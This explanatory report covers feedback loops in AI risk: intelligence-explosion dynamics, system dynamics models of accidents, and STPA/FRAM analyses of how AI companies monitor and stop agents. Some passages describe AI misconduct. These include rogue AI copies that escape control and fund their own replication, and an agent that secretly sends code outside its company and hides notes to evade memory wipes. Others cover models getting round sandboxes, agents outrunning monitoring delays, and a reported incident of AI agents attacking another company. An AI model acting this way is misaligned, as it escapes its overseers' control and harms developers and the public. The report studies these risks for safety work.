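In many economic models, a gain above 1 makes capability reach infinity at a finite date. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this result depends on ignoring the time it takes to go round the loop, which he calls the generation time.

He discusses a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI systems do all the work of making computers faster and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. After four years, computers have doubled in speed infinitely many times.

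Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because engineers still have to make and install the chips. After four years, speed has doubled five times, so computers are 32 times as fast. From then on, speed increases 16-fold each year, which is very rapid but still ordinary exponential growth. Ord proves that, however much each generation improves on the last, capability can reach infinity by a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

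His argument bears on the calculation by Chan and colleagues, in which the ninth doubling would take about two weeks. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Progress could still be that fast on average if each new model brought several doublings at once, or if companies kept improving a model without retraining it. Otherwise, training time would slow the loop before progress became ten times as fast.

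Ord also shows that no measurement of the loop today can prove or rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on how the loop behaves at every later level of capability. He would still count an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion. The choice of scale also matters. If a system's score doubles every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year, so the same growth is exponential on one scale and linear on the other. Algorithmic efficiency partly avoids this problem because it has a natural unit, the amount of compute saved, but efficiency is not the same as intelligence.

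These points weaken the case for infinite growth more than the case for danger. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as years of progress happening in months, which does not require capability to approach infinity. Ord agrees that even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous, because a decade of progress would happen every year.

### Slowing the loop and lowering its gain

Some safety measures lengthen each cycle of the loop, and others reduce its gain. If the two laboratories with a joint gain of 1.1 complete a cycle every six months, the effect of an improvement grows by 21% a year. A mandatory pause between models that doubles the cycle to a year would slow this growth to 10% a year but not end it. If the laboratories instead share less, and the cross gains fall from 0.5 to 0.3, the joint gain falls to 0.9 and the effect fades.

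| Measure | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Pauses between models | Time per cycle |
| Less money or staff for research | Speed of progress |
| Limits on the use of AI in research | Gain within a laboratory |
| Less sharing of advances between laboratories | Gain between laboratories |
| A fixed cap on training compute | Gain of the loop through money and training compute |

Some of the measures that policymakers discuss do not fit neatly into one row of the table. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period, and Ord mentions a similar speed limit. Such a limit holds back progress while it is in force, but acceleration can resume if the gain is still above 1 when the limit ends. Ord also suggests that companies should report their generation times, which would show whether the cycle was getting shorter.

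Slowing the loop still helps because it gives people time to test systems and prepare. Lowering the gain also has drawbacks. Laboratories that share less may also share less of their safety research, and Chan and colleagues note that the spread of AI capabilities could help prevent any one company or state from becoming too powerful. A loop with a gain of 0.9 would still eventually multiply an outside push tenfold, so bringing the gain just below 1 does not make the loop weak.

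A rule that people must approve AI-written research before a company uses it could lengthen the cycle or lower the reproduction number. If reviewers take three months and then approve everything, the rule only lengthens the cycle. If they reject a third of the contributions that would have helped, a reproduction number of 1.2 falls to 0.8.

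## Stocks, flows and delays in system dynamics

Loop gain shows whether a small change grows or fades, but not how large each quantity will be next month. The gain itself can also change as the quantities grow. To estimate those sizes, an analyst can write an equation for how each quantity changes from one week to the next and have a computer calculate the values week by week. System dynamics, which the engineer Jay Forrester developed at MIT in the late 1950s, takes this approach. John Sterman's *Business Dynamics* (2000) is the field's best-known textbook.

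The equations distinguish stocks, such as the water in a bath or the number of people a company employs, from flows. A flow is the rate at which a stock fills or drains, such as litres per minute or hires per month. Every stock obeys the same rule:

stock next week = stock this week + inflow − outflow

Flows usually depend on stocks, and this dependence creates the loops in the model. For example, a company's staff do work that earns money to hire more staff.

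A stock can keep rising while its inflow falls. If a company hires 50 people in March and 30 in April, and 10 leave each month, its staff grows by 40 and then by 20. The number of AI chips in use also keeps growing in a year when sales fall, as long as owners retire fewer chips than they buy.

Most models also contain delays. *A System Dynamics Analysis of the Westray Mine Disaster* (Cooke, 2002) uses a common kind in its model of a coal mine, where managers take 52 weeks to add capacity. In the equations, they close 1/52 of the remaining gap between the capacity they have and the capacity they want each week, so nearly two-thirds of the new capacity is ready after one year and 95% after three.

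A delay can make a balancing loop overshoot. For example, when hot water takes time to reach a shower, someone may turn the tap towards hot, feel no change, turn it further and get scalded.

### What a causal loop diagram leaves out

Analysts often start with a causal loop diagram, which names the quantities and connects them with arrows, each with a sign showing its polarity. A plus sign means that more of the cause leads to more of the effect, and a minus sign means that it leads to less. The Systems Thinker, a newsletter for practitioners, recommends the diagrams for quickly capturing a hypothesis and drawing out team members' beliefs. Some arrows need splitting before they can have a sign. An arrow from price to revenue is one example, because a higher price brings in more money per sale but usually reduces the number of sales.

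Many diagrams use the letters S and O instead, for changes in the "same" or "opposite" direction. In *Problems in Causal Loop Diagrams Revisited*, Richardson returns to an argument from his 1986 paper and shows that these labels fail for every arrow from a flow to a stock. His example is an epidemic from which nobody recovers. New infections add to the number of sick people, so the diagram puts an S on the arrow from the infection rate to the number of sick people. Late in the epidemic the infection rate falls, but the number of sick people keeps rising, because even a low rate adds to it.

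Every loop in a complete model contains at least one stock, and therefore at least one arrow with this problem. Richardson prefers plus and minus signs because "plus" can also mean "adds to". The Systems Thinker helped popularise the letters, but its article *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams* recommends the signs for the same reason.

Even correct signs don't determine how the system behaves. The loop of capability and compute had the same signs whether it settled or grew without limit, because the outcome depended on the strength of its links. Many systems also contain a reinforcing loop and a balancing loop that act on the same quantity, and the signs do not show which is stronger. The loop that mainly determines the behaviour at a given time is called dominant, and dominance can shift from one loop to another as the stocks change.

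### The Westray mine

Researchers have long used system dynamics to study accidents. *The Application of System Dynamics Modelling to System Safety Improvement*, by Shire, Jun and Robinson, reviews forty studies that applied it to safety problems. Cooke's study is a good example because he ran the same diagram at several different strengths.

The Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia exploded on 9 May 1992, about a year after it opened, and killed 26 miners. In Cooke's model, incidents such as roof falls reduce the mine's capacity, so orders pile up. Managers then push harder for coal and give safety less priority, which makes conditions more dangerous and causes more incidents, forming a reinforcing loop. But managers also take safety more seriously when the number of incidents rises, which forms a balancing loop.

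An exponent in the model sets how strongly production pressure reduces managers' commitment to safety. Cooke varied this exponent and the size of the losses.

| Run | Result |
|---|---|
| One incident a week, each costing 1% of capacity | The backlog of orders returns to normal within two years, but the incident rate fluctuates for longer |
| Four a week, each costing 5% | Capacity falls to a third within a year, commitment to safety collapses and incidents rise exponentially |
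| The same losses, exponent 0.3 | Incidents swing between 15 and 50 a week, in cycles of about 150 weeks |
| The same losses, exponent 0.01 | Incidents stay under control and return to four a week after about 900 weeks |

All four runs share the same causal loop diagram. With heavy losses, the reinforcing loop dominates unless something weakens the link from production pressure to safety. When Cooke almost removes that link, the mine still loses a lot of capacity, but it does not become steadily more dangerous.

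The delays also make the results of safety measures hard to see. In the run with small losses, the incident rate reaches its lowest point up to 50 weeks after managers' commitment to safety peaks. A manager who judged a safety campaign after six months might therefore decide it had failed. Once the incident rate is low, managers turn to other priorities, and the rate rises again.

The model gives a plausible account of how conditions at Westray got worse, but it is weak evidence that the account is correct. Cooke took much of the structure from the findings of the public inquiry, so agreement with the inquiry does not test the model. He had little data for many of the relationships and gave them simple mathematical forms. The model leaves out the geology of a coal seam that had killed more than 650 people before Westray opened. It also does not include an explosion, and Cooke treats the exponential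 rise in incidents as the equivalent of one.

### Collapse under small interruptions

In 1977, a bomb attack closed the airport where two Boeing 747s were due to land, and they diverted to Tenerife. The KLM crew faced a limit on their working hours, a runway too narrow for normal manoeuvres, drifting cloud and garbled messages from the control tower. None of these problems was very unusual. The KLM captain began his take-off without clearance and hit the other 747, which the cloud had hidden, killing 583 people.

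*Disaster Dynamics* (Rudolph and Repenning, 2002) models how a large number of ordinary problems can overwhelm a crew or an organisation. The stock is the number of unresolved interruptions. It grows as new interruptions arrive and shrinks as people resolve them correctly. A larger stock creates more stress.

A little stress makes people work faster, which reduces the stock. This is a balancing loop. Beyond a certain point, more stress makes people slower and more prone to error. The stock then grows, which raises stress and lowers performance further. This reinforcing loop now dominates the balancing one.

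Rudolph and Repenning tested the model with a one-minute burst of interruptions. When they doubled the normal arrival rate for that minute, the system recovered. When they raised it by 120%, the system collapsed, even though the arrival rate had returned to normal. The normal rate was ten a minute, so the two bursts differed by only two interruptions.

The tipping point between recovery and collapse is the stock of unresolved interruptions at which people resolve interruptions exactly as fast as new ones arrive, and any further stress would slow them down. Just below this point the stock shrinks, and just above it the stock grows. The tipping point lies past the peak of performance, so a system can pass the peak and still recover, as long as people resolve interruptions faster than new ones arrive.

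Random variation can also make the system collapse. In one pair of simulations with the same average arrival rate, doubling the variation caused a collapse after about an hour. At the lowest level of variation that Rudolph and Repenning studied in detail, the system survived for between 78 and 15,000 minutes (more than ten days). A long run without trouble was therefore poor evidence that the system was safe.

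The assumption that performance first rises and then falls with stress comes from psychology, where it is controversial. Rudolph and Repenning argue that the evidence is better for urgent tasks lasting minutes or hours, which are the ones they model. The tipping point exists even under the weaker assumption that unresolved problems accumulate and that a large enough accumulation makes people less effective. Extra staff or better teamwork can move the tipping point further away, but people can still have more work than they can handle.

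Rudolph and Repenning had no data from a real collapse to compare with the model, and they started from an existing analysis of Tenerife, so the model cannot prove what happened there. Experts on unfamiliar emergencies often tell people to step back and rethink, but an overloaded crew does not have time for that. The model implies that a fixed rule or a quick reduction in the workload may work better. On one overloaded aircraft carrier, controllers sent a damaged plane to an airstrip on land. It ran out of fuel on the way and the crew ejected, but the other aircraft landed safely.

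### A backlog of unreviewed changes

The same structure can appear in an AI company. Suppose AI agents change the company's software, the changes go live at once, and staff review them afterwards. The agents make 100 changes in week 0, and the number grows by 5% each week. Staff can review 120 changes a week. All the numbers in this example are invented.

For the first three weeks, the staff keep up. By the end of week 12, 260 unreviewed changes are live, and the newest will wait more than two weeks for a review.

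Now suppose a backlog also slows the staff, because they have to sort through it and because later changes build on earlier ones. For every ten changes waiting at the start of a week, they review one fewer that week.

| Week | New changes | Backlog if the staff's speed is constant | Backlog if the backlog slows the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 122 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 134 | 23 | 24 |
| 8 | 148 | 72 | 80 |
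| 10 | 163 | 150 | 178 |
| 11 | 171 | 201 | 247 |
| 12 | 180 | 260 | 331 |

The two versions look similar for about two months. They differ most when the managers try to recover by cutting the agents back to 100 changes a week. If the staff work at a constant speed, the backlog then shrinks by 20 changes a week, so even a backlog of 260 takes only 13 weeks to clear.

In the version where the backlog slows the staff, the tipping point is 200, because at that backlog the staff review exactly 100 a week. If the managers cut back after week 10, the backlog of 178 slowly disappears. If they wait until after week 11, the backlog of 247 keeps growing, even though the agents make no more changes than in week 0. By the end of week 12, the managers need a stronger measure. Stopping all new changes for one week lowers the backlog from 331 to 245, which is still above the tipping point, but a second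 week lowers it to 149.

In this example, every reviewer comes to work and every tool functions, so an analyst who builds a fault tree by asking which part could break may miss the problem. The tree can include the event "more than 200 changes are waiting", but the analyst needs a model of the stock to know when that event will occur.

The obvious remedy is to hire more reviewers, which is a balancing loop with a delay. Suppose reviewers work at a constant speed, and managers notice the backlog in week 6 and decide to raise capacity from 120 to 180 changes a week, well above the 134 arriving that week. If the new reviewers could start at once, they would clear the backlog within a week, and no new one would form until week 13. But if hiring and training take until week 14, the agents will by then be making 198 changes a week, and the backlog will have reached 329 and will still be growing.

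### AI copies that pay for themselves

Another AI scenario with a stock is "rogue replication", a threat METR described in 2024. In it, a system escapes its developer's control, earns money and spends it on running more copies of itself. The stock is the number of copies, which rises as the system adds new ones and falls as defenders shut them down.

Suppose each copy earns 20 a week after running costs, and setting up another costs 100. Every five copies can then fund one new copy a week, so the stock grows by 20% a week if nobody intervenes. If defenders shut down 15% of the copies each week, the stock grows by 5% a week and doubles in about 14 weeks. If they shut down 25%, it shrinks by 5% a week.

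The result depends on the difference between two rates, so a small error in either can change the prediction from growth to decline. If the true shutdown rate is 15% but an analyst estimates 22%, the analyst will predict that the copies die out, when in fact they double several times a year.

Detection delays also affect whether the stock grows. At a shutdown rate of 25% a week, a copy runs for four weeks on average and earns 80, which pays for only 0.8 of a replacement. If defenders cannot detect a copy in its first four weeks, it runs for eight weeks on average and pays for 1.6 replacements. The stock then grows by about 11% a week and doubles in roughly seven weeks, even though defenders still shut down a quarter of the detectable copies each week. Finding copies sooner may therefore help more than shutting down a larger share of the copies that are already detectable.

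The growth cannot continue forever, because the copies compete for the same paid work. Suppose the surplus per copy falls steadily from 20, when there are few copies, to zero when there are 10,000. With a 15% shutdown rate and no delay in detection, 100 copies would multiply as follows.

| Week | Unlimited market | Limited market |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 26 | 360 | 320 |
| 52 | 1,260 | 870 |
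| 78 | 4,500 | 1,660 |
| 104 | 16,000 | 2,200 |

In the limited market, the number of copies approaches 2,500. At that size, each copy earns a surplus of 15, which pays for just enough new copies to replace those that defenders shut down. The weekly increase grows until there are 1,250 copies, then shrinks as dominance shifts from the reinforcing loop of earning and copying to the balancing loop of competition. The two markets would be hard to tell apart using data from only the first six months.

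The balancing loop also counteracts one-time shutdowns. If defenders shut down half of the 2,500 copies in a single operation, the rest face less competition and earn more, so the stock recovers to 2,250 in about 43 weeks. If they instead raise the weekly shutdown rate from 15% to 18% and keep it there, the stock settles at 1,000.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) describes a similar recovery in a model of a whole economy, where AI capacity is a stock that households build up by saving. Capacity falls by 20% in the period after a loss. AI services become scarcer, which gives AI agents a stronger incentive to use their capacity productively instead of diverting it. The probability of a further loss drops from 4.88% to 2.97%. As saving rebuilds the stock, diversion and risk rise again. A fall in risk just after an accident may therefore be temporary, even if nobody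 becomes careless.

### Models of AI competition and regulation

Several other recent models apply the same approach to AI policy, though not all their builders call it system dynamics. RAND, an American research organisation, models competition between two economies to develop artificial general intelligence, with stocks of technology and hardware. Better technology is used more widely, and companies learn from that use how to improve it further. Successful use also pays for more infrastructure. A hardware shortage can limit how far the leading economy gets ahead, so RAND varies the strength of this limit and simulates each case many times.

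*Systems dynamics model for pausing AI*, a project from the 2026 round of the research programme AISC, adds the public and the government. It connects AI capability development, harm to the public and regulation. If harm leads to stricter rules that slow development, the three form a balancing loop. Its delays could be long, because harm may appear only after people have used a system for some time, and governments then need time to write rules. Capability continues to grow during both delays.

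A delay can also affect whether companies keep an agreement to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses such agreements with game theory. The longer a rival takes to respond, the larger the lead a company can gain by breaking the agreement, and so the more tempting it is to do so. Faster detection would reduce that temptation, just as it reduced the growth of the AI copies.

These models are useful for showing which delays and links matter, but their forecasts deserve much less trust. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* presents a model of an "oversight race" as a proof of concept for part of an early warning system, and states that no such system exists yet. Moosavihaghighi's *System Dynamics Analysis of AI's Socioeconomic Impact* makes stronger claims from simulations of the American labour market, one of which is that the growth of the Chinese company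 DeepSeek could raise unemployment in the United States to 6.5% if the government does not intervene. This figure depends on every link between one company's growth and a national economy, so an error in any important link could change it.

Calibration, or choosing numbers to match the real world, is hard even for simple models. In the backlog example with reviewers at constant speed, the backlog after 12 weeks is 76 if changes grow by 3% a week, 260 if they grow by 5%, and 493 if they grow by 7%. A company could measure that growth rate fairly well from its own records, but nobody has comparable records of governments responding to AI disasters.

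Analysts can at least check that a model behaves sensibly under extreme conditions. Cooke started his simulated mine with a single miner and no incidents. The managers hired quickly but provided almost no training, because there were no incidents, and the mine ended up with 85 miners. With an incident every ten weeks, they trained their staff and needed only 69. This odd result makes some sense given the model's assumptions, but the test only shows whether the equations are consistent with those assumptions. Another analyst could start from different assumptions and write equally consistent equations.

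### From a stock to the probability of an event

A basic system dynamics model always produces the same backlog curve from the same inputs, and it does not include the probability that one of the unreviewed changes will cause an accident. A fault tree can estimate that probability but does not show how the backlog changes over time, so some risk analysts combine the two methods.

*Incorporating organizational factors into Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) of complex socio-technical systems* (Mohaghegh, Kazemi and Mosleh, 2009) sets out such a hybrid because standard risk assessments did little to represent the organisational causes of accidents. Mohaghegh's 2007 dissertation, *On the Theoretical Foundations and Principles of Organizational Safety Risk Analysis*, also uses a hybrid that includes a Bayesian network, an event sequence diagram and a fault tree. A related approach, *Hybrid Causal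 Logic Methodology for Risk Assessment*, arranges the methods in layers. Event sequences describe the possible kinds of accident, and the layers beneath can include human and organisational causes, such as the influence of regulators.

The backlog example shows how a stock model and a fault tree can be used together. Suppose one change in 10,000 is dangerous, and an incident happens if a dangerous change is live and unreviewed AND the company's monitoring misses it. The reviewers also run the monitoring. It misses a dangerous change with probability 0.1 when there is no backlog, and this rises by one percentage point for every ten changes waiting. The stock model, which assumes reviewers work at a constant speed, gives the backlog for each week, and the fault tree combines the probabilities of the two conditions.

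| Week | Backlog | A dangerous change is live and unreviewed | Monitoring misses it | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23 | 0.2% | 12% | 0.03% |
| 8 | 72 | 0.7% | 17% | 0.12% |
| 10 | 150 | 1.5% | 25% | 0.37% |
| 12 | 260 | 2.6% | 36% | 0.93% |

Each row describes the risk from the changes waiting at the end of that week. The backlog is 11 times as large in week 12 as in week 6, but the risk is about 30 times as large because the backlog affects both events. An analyst who updated the number of unreviewed changes but left the monitoring probability at 0.1 would estimate the risk in week 12 at 0.26%.

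The analyst can also allow for uncertainty about the stock model. If growth rates of 3%, 5% and 7% a week are equally likely, the average risk in week 12 is 1.3%. This is higher than the 0.93% for 5% growth because fast growth adds more risk than slow growth removes. Averaging the two event probabilities separately and then multiplying them gives only 1.0%, which is too low because both probabilities are high when growth is fast. The analyst should therefore run the fault tree once for each growth rate and average the resulting risks.

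In this example, information passes only from the stock model to the tree. This is enough to estimate the chance of a first incident, but an incident would also change the stocks. The managers might stop the agents for two weeks, which would reduce the backlog, or move reviewers to the investigation, which would increase it. To include this loop, the analyst has to run the two models together, one simulated week at a time, and decide at random whether an incident occurs each week. In Cooke's model of Westray, losses from earlier incidents increased the pressure that led to later ones, which suggests that the managers' response could matter a great deal.

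## Control structures: analysing the feedback that keeps an AI system safe

In the backlog example, the managers could stop the AI agents in time only if someone told them how many unreviewed changes were waiting. Much of an AI system's safety depends on balancing loops like this one, in which people or programs watch a process and step in when it goes wrong. An analyst can study such a loop without equations by working out who is watching, what they can see, what they can do, and how long each step takes.

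The safety engineer Nancy Leveson built her alternative to event chains around these loops. Her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats accidents as failures of control (Leveson 2011, *Engineering a Safer World*).

### Controllers, feedback and process models

A safety constraint is a condition that a system must meet to stay safe, such as a chemical reactor staying below a certain temperature. A controller, which may be a person, a team or a computer program, enforces the constraint. It influences the process it controls through control actions, such as opening a valve, and learns about that process through feedback, such as a temperature reading.

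Most controllers have controllers above them. In aviation, legislators set rules for regulators, regulators set rules for airlines, and airline managers set procedures for pilots. Reports of accidents and other problems travel back up. A control structure is a map of all the controllers, the actions they can take and the feedback they receive.

Every controller also needs a process model, which represents the current state of the process and how that state can change. A thermostat needs little more than the current temperature and the target. The manager of an oil refinery needs to know the condition of the safety equipment and how well the staff are trained. Many accidents happen because a process model is wrong. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, operators sent a command to a valve and their instruments wrongly indicated that it had moved, because the instruments showed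 the electrical signal to the valve instead of its position.

A process model can also be wrong when all the equipment works. The United States lost a Milstar satellite because of a typing error in the data for its launch vehicle's computer. Nobody had tested the software with the real data, because each group involved in testing assumed that another group had done so.

Control can also fail over time. One cause is delay. A water company can quickly measure how much chlorine is left in the supply, but this gives only a rough warning of contamination. Laboratory samples are more accurate but take longer. Another cause is a change in one part of a system without matching changes elsewhere, which Leveson calls "asynchronous evolution". For example, the Ariane 5 rocket kept the guidance software from Ariane 4 but flew a different path, and it was lost shortly after launch.

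### The four steps of STPA

STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method for finding such problems before an accident. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give practical guidance on its four steps:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under the worst conditions. For example, two aircraft flying too close together is a hazard, and a collision is a loss. Reversing the hazard gives a safety constraint, which is that aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart.
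2. Model the control structure.
3. Identify unsafe control actions, meaning actions or omissions that would lead to a hazard in some circumstances.
4. Identify loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might happen, or why a safe one might not work.

In the third step, the analyst checks every control action for four kinds of problem. The table applies them to a command that shuts down an AI agent.

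| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The agent sends confidential code outside the company, and nobody shuts it down |
| Given when it causes a hazard | Staff shut the agent down halfway through a database change, which corrupts the data |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | Staff shut the agent down after its harmful code has gone live |
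| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Staff restart the agent before they have found the cause of the problem |

The second row is easy to overlook, because people tend to think of shutting a system down as always safe.

The fourth step is more open-ended. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a more formal version to help beginners who get stuck and to make gaps easier to find. It sorts scenarios by where the control loop goes wrong:

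- The controller has correct feedback but makes an unsafe decision.
- The controller makes an unsafe decision because the feedback is wrong, late or missing.
- The controller makes the right decision, but the command never reaches the process or is not carried out properly.
- The command arrives, but the process does not respond as expected.

### Stopping a coding agent too late

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to an AI agent that writes software inside the company that developed it. The paper models a generic company, using public documents from developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and assumes that the company already has substantial safeguards, including automated monitoring and human review of the agent's code.

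They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. By this definition, a company can lose control of an agent that obeys every command, if the commands come too late.

Their control structure has three controllers. The safety and security team can stop a running copy of the agent or replace its output with that of a more trusted model. The software engineer can give the agent instructions, change its permissions or stop it. The agent is the third controller, because it acts on the company's software by writing code and running commands. It is also a process that the engineer and the safety team have to control.

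Carlucci and colleagues list eight hazards and illustrate the method with one of them, safeguards that do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy. The corresponding constraint requires the safeguards to match or exceed the model's capabilities at all times. If the model outgrows its safeguards, a backup constraint requires the company to detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what the existing ones can cover.

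This hazard resembles event A in the small fault tree, which occurs when the system is capable enough to get round the company's controls. The backup constraint adds a balancing loop, because a gain in capability should lead to stronger safeguards or tighter restrictions. The loop works only if someone measures capability and someone has the power to act on the result.

One unsafe control action that can lead to this hazard is a stop command from the safety team that comes after the agent has produced something harmful. Carlucci and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that the team may recognise the danger but have to follow a procedure that takes too long, or that the warning may be delayed in a queue or lost on its way to the team.

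An agent can keep making changes during such a delay. According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI reports that a person reviews a flagged interaction about 30 minutes after it ends. If the agent goes straight on to its next task and makes one change every two minutes (a rate assumed for illustration), it will make about 15 more changes before anyone looks at the first alert.

The full delay can be much longer, because the 30 minutes begin only when the interaction ends, and agents sometimes work on a single task for hours or even a day. If an agent makes a harmful change ten minutes into a one-hour task, and the company then takes an hour to authorise a shutdown, the full delay is 2 hours 20 minutes.

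| Source of delay | Minutes | Further changes by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The rest of the task | 50 | 25 |
| Waiting for a person to review the alert | 30 | 15 |
| Waiting for permission to stop the agent | 60 | 30 |
| Total | 140 | 70 |

In this example, reviewing alerts twice as fast would prevent only seven or eight of the 70 changes. Letting the reviewer stop the agent without permission would prevent 30. Leveson describes delegating responsibility in this way as a common response to delays, because people lower in the hierarchy get the information sooner. But they may stop the agent when nothing is wrong. Carlucci and colleagues warn that such a false alarm can damage trust between controllers, making staff slower to give or obey the next stop command.

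The company can also make the delay matter less. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that a company whose agent works faster than its oversight should slow the agent down or hold back its output. If all 70 changes wait in a separate copy of the codebase until someone has reviewed them, a late alert does much less harm, although the backlog will grow if the reviewers cannot keep up. Another option is to use restrictions that need no feedback. A sandbox, for example, is a closed environment in which certain actions are impossible, so nobody has to notice and stop them. Sandboxes can have flaws, however, and Carlucci and colleagues cite cases in which a model got round its restrictions.

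Even a stop command sent quickly may not be enough, because automated systems may already have copied the harmful code elsewhere, or the agent may have started other programs that keep running after it stops.

An incident in July 2026 involved a much longer delay. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's own *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible, and then moved to contain them. By then the attack had been over for a week, so even a stop command that worked perfectly could not have prevented it.

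The dates alone do not show what caused the delay. Monitoring might have missed the agents' activity, an alert might have waited for review, or staff might have misread what they saw. Each cause would need a different remedy. The 30-minute figure for coding agents would not have identified the cause either, since it applies only to activity that a monitor has flagged.

An analyst could add "the stop command comes too late" to a fault tree as a basic event and estimate its probability from records of past delays. STPA is useful earlier, because checking every command for timing problems makes the analyst less likely to leave this event out.

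### When staff know about the danger but do not act

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) also examines a late shutdown, but with a different cause. It studies an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might secretly be working against it. The loss to prevent is the theft of the company's code. The scenario comes from an existing sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe.

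In one of Mylius's loss scenarios, the responsible team notices that the agent is trying to send code outside the company but delays the shutdown because the company is under competitive pressure to finish important research. The team believes it can let the agent complete the task under closer monitoring. Security staff who disagree lack the authority to overrule the research managers. Faster monitoring would not help, because the feedback arrived in time.

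Mylius adds that the delay sets a precedent for overriding security procedures when they conflict with business priorities. If each override makes the next one easier, the overrides form a reinforcing loop that weakens the company's controls.

His analysis also shows how a safeguard can work as designed and still fail to protect the company. The company wipes the agent's memory between tasks so that the agent cannot build up a plan across them. In one scenario, a software bug stops the wipe from working and nobody checks the result. In another, the agent hides notes to itself in small changes to files that it is allowed to edit. Testing the wipe would reveal the bug, but the notes would survive even if the wipe worked.

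Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that an unstructured analysis might miss. His study is only weak evidence for this, because the safety case he started from was a sketch that was never meant to be complete. He does not claim that other systematic methods would have missed the same causes. Trials that compare STPA with other methods are a better test.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) is more general. It provides a table of ways people might lose control of a system that contains AI, for analysts to use as prompts when studying a particular system. Its basic model has a human controller and a single feedback loop.

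Several of their causes also explain why a shutdown might come late or never. The company may depend on the AI for revenue, other organisations may need it to provide essential services, or managers may have staked their reputations on it. The small fault tree records this dependence as a yes-or-no event, C. In the control structure, the dependence is a reason a controller might not use a working stop command.

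Barrett and colleagues also consider an AI that acts much faster than its human controllers. If the controllers cannot react in time, they have to predict what it will do and act in advance. Their predictions may be poor, because the AI is complex and may even be trying to mislead them. This limits how much a company can gain from quicker reviews.

They tried the table on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to search chat messages for bomb threats. Many of the general causes applied, and they found the table easy to use. The test does not show whether using the table would reveal faults that the operators of a real system had missed.

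Barrett and colleagues' detailed analysis leaves out AI systems that improve themselves, systems with several AI agents, and systems with no single controller, so it does not cover the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, or an incident like the one at Hugging Face, which involved a large group of agents. They also leave open whether the approach can be used for AI far more capable than people. They suggest that if no effective control structure is possible for such a system, trying to model one could at least show designers that they should not build the system.

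### Who has the power to restrict a model

In Mylius's scenario, the security staff had no authority to enforce a shutdown. Carlucci and colleagues used a related method, STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), to examine how AI companies assign such powers. The analyst starts from a description of how a system is supposed to operate and checks whether every control loop has a named controller, a control action, a process to act on, and feedback about the result.

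AI companies do not publish a single description of this kind, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for their generic company, based on published safety frameworks, risk reports, model descriptions, and laws such as California's SB 53. They recorded missing elements as gaps rather than guessing what companies do in practice.

They found about 50 points where the description was incomplete or inconsistent. It was fairly detailed about monitoring and enforcement, but much less so about who sets policy. Four control actions had no named controller:

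- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the model may use
- assessing catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of AI, and summarising them every quarter
- pausing or restricting a model, or moving its work elsewhere
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

Carlucci and colleagues also found that the published frameworks name someone with the authority to widen a model's deployment, but nobody with matching authority to narrow it. For example, a senior safety executive can approve temporary internal use before a full audit is complete.

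This finding needs qualifying because Carlucci and colleagues' own list of control actions includes the same executive's power to "authorise or restrict" capability levels and the scope of deployment. The clearer gap is that no named person can pull back a model already in use if the company loses confidence in it. The backup constraint requires this power when a model outgrows its safeguards.

Someone at the company may hold this power under internal rules that are not in the published documents. But if staff have to work out during an emergency who is allowed to restrict the model, getting permission could easily take several hours rather than the one hour in the earlier example.

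The documents also leave out who writes many of the rules that the safeguards enforce. For example, an automated system may check each command against a list of permitted commands, but no published source identifies who maintains the list. Staff may approve a hundred reasonable exceptions one at a time without anyone checking what the agent can do with all of them together.

### Safeguards that weaken without breaking

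To study gradual changes like this, Carlucci and colleagues used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which was designed for accidents that arise from ordinary variations in people's work, with no single part failing. The analyst first lists the activities, or functions, that make up the work, and notes for each what starts it, what it produces, what it uses, what regulates it, what must be true beforehand, and any time limits. Two functions are connected if the output of one affects the other. The analyst then considers what could happen if several outputs vary at once, each within its acceptable range.

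The model of the AI company has six functions:

- a developer assigns work to the agent and submits the results
- the agent writes and runs code
- reviewers and automated tests decide whether to accept the code
- a monitoring team checks the agent's activity
- other staff provide the computing equipment
- managers and safety staff set policies and permissions

The reviewer decides whether to accept code using the outputs of four of the other functions: the developer's submission, the agent's code and explanation, the company's review rules, and the monitoring team's risk score. However, Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that takes place after the agent has finished a session, so the risk score may arrive after the reviewer has accepted the code.

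Carlucci and colleagues describe four ways in which such a system could become less safe. In one, several safeguards gradually loosen at once because the same pressures for speed and convenience affect every safeguard. Staff grant exceptions, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and leave the review rules unchanged while the agent produces more code.

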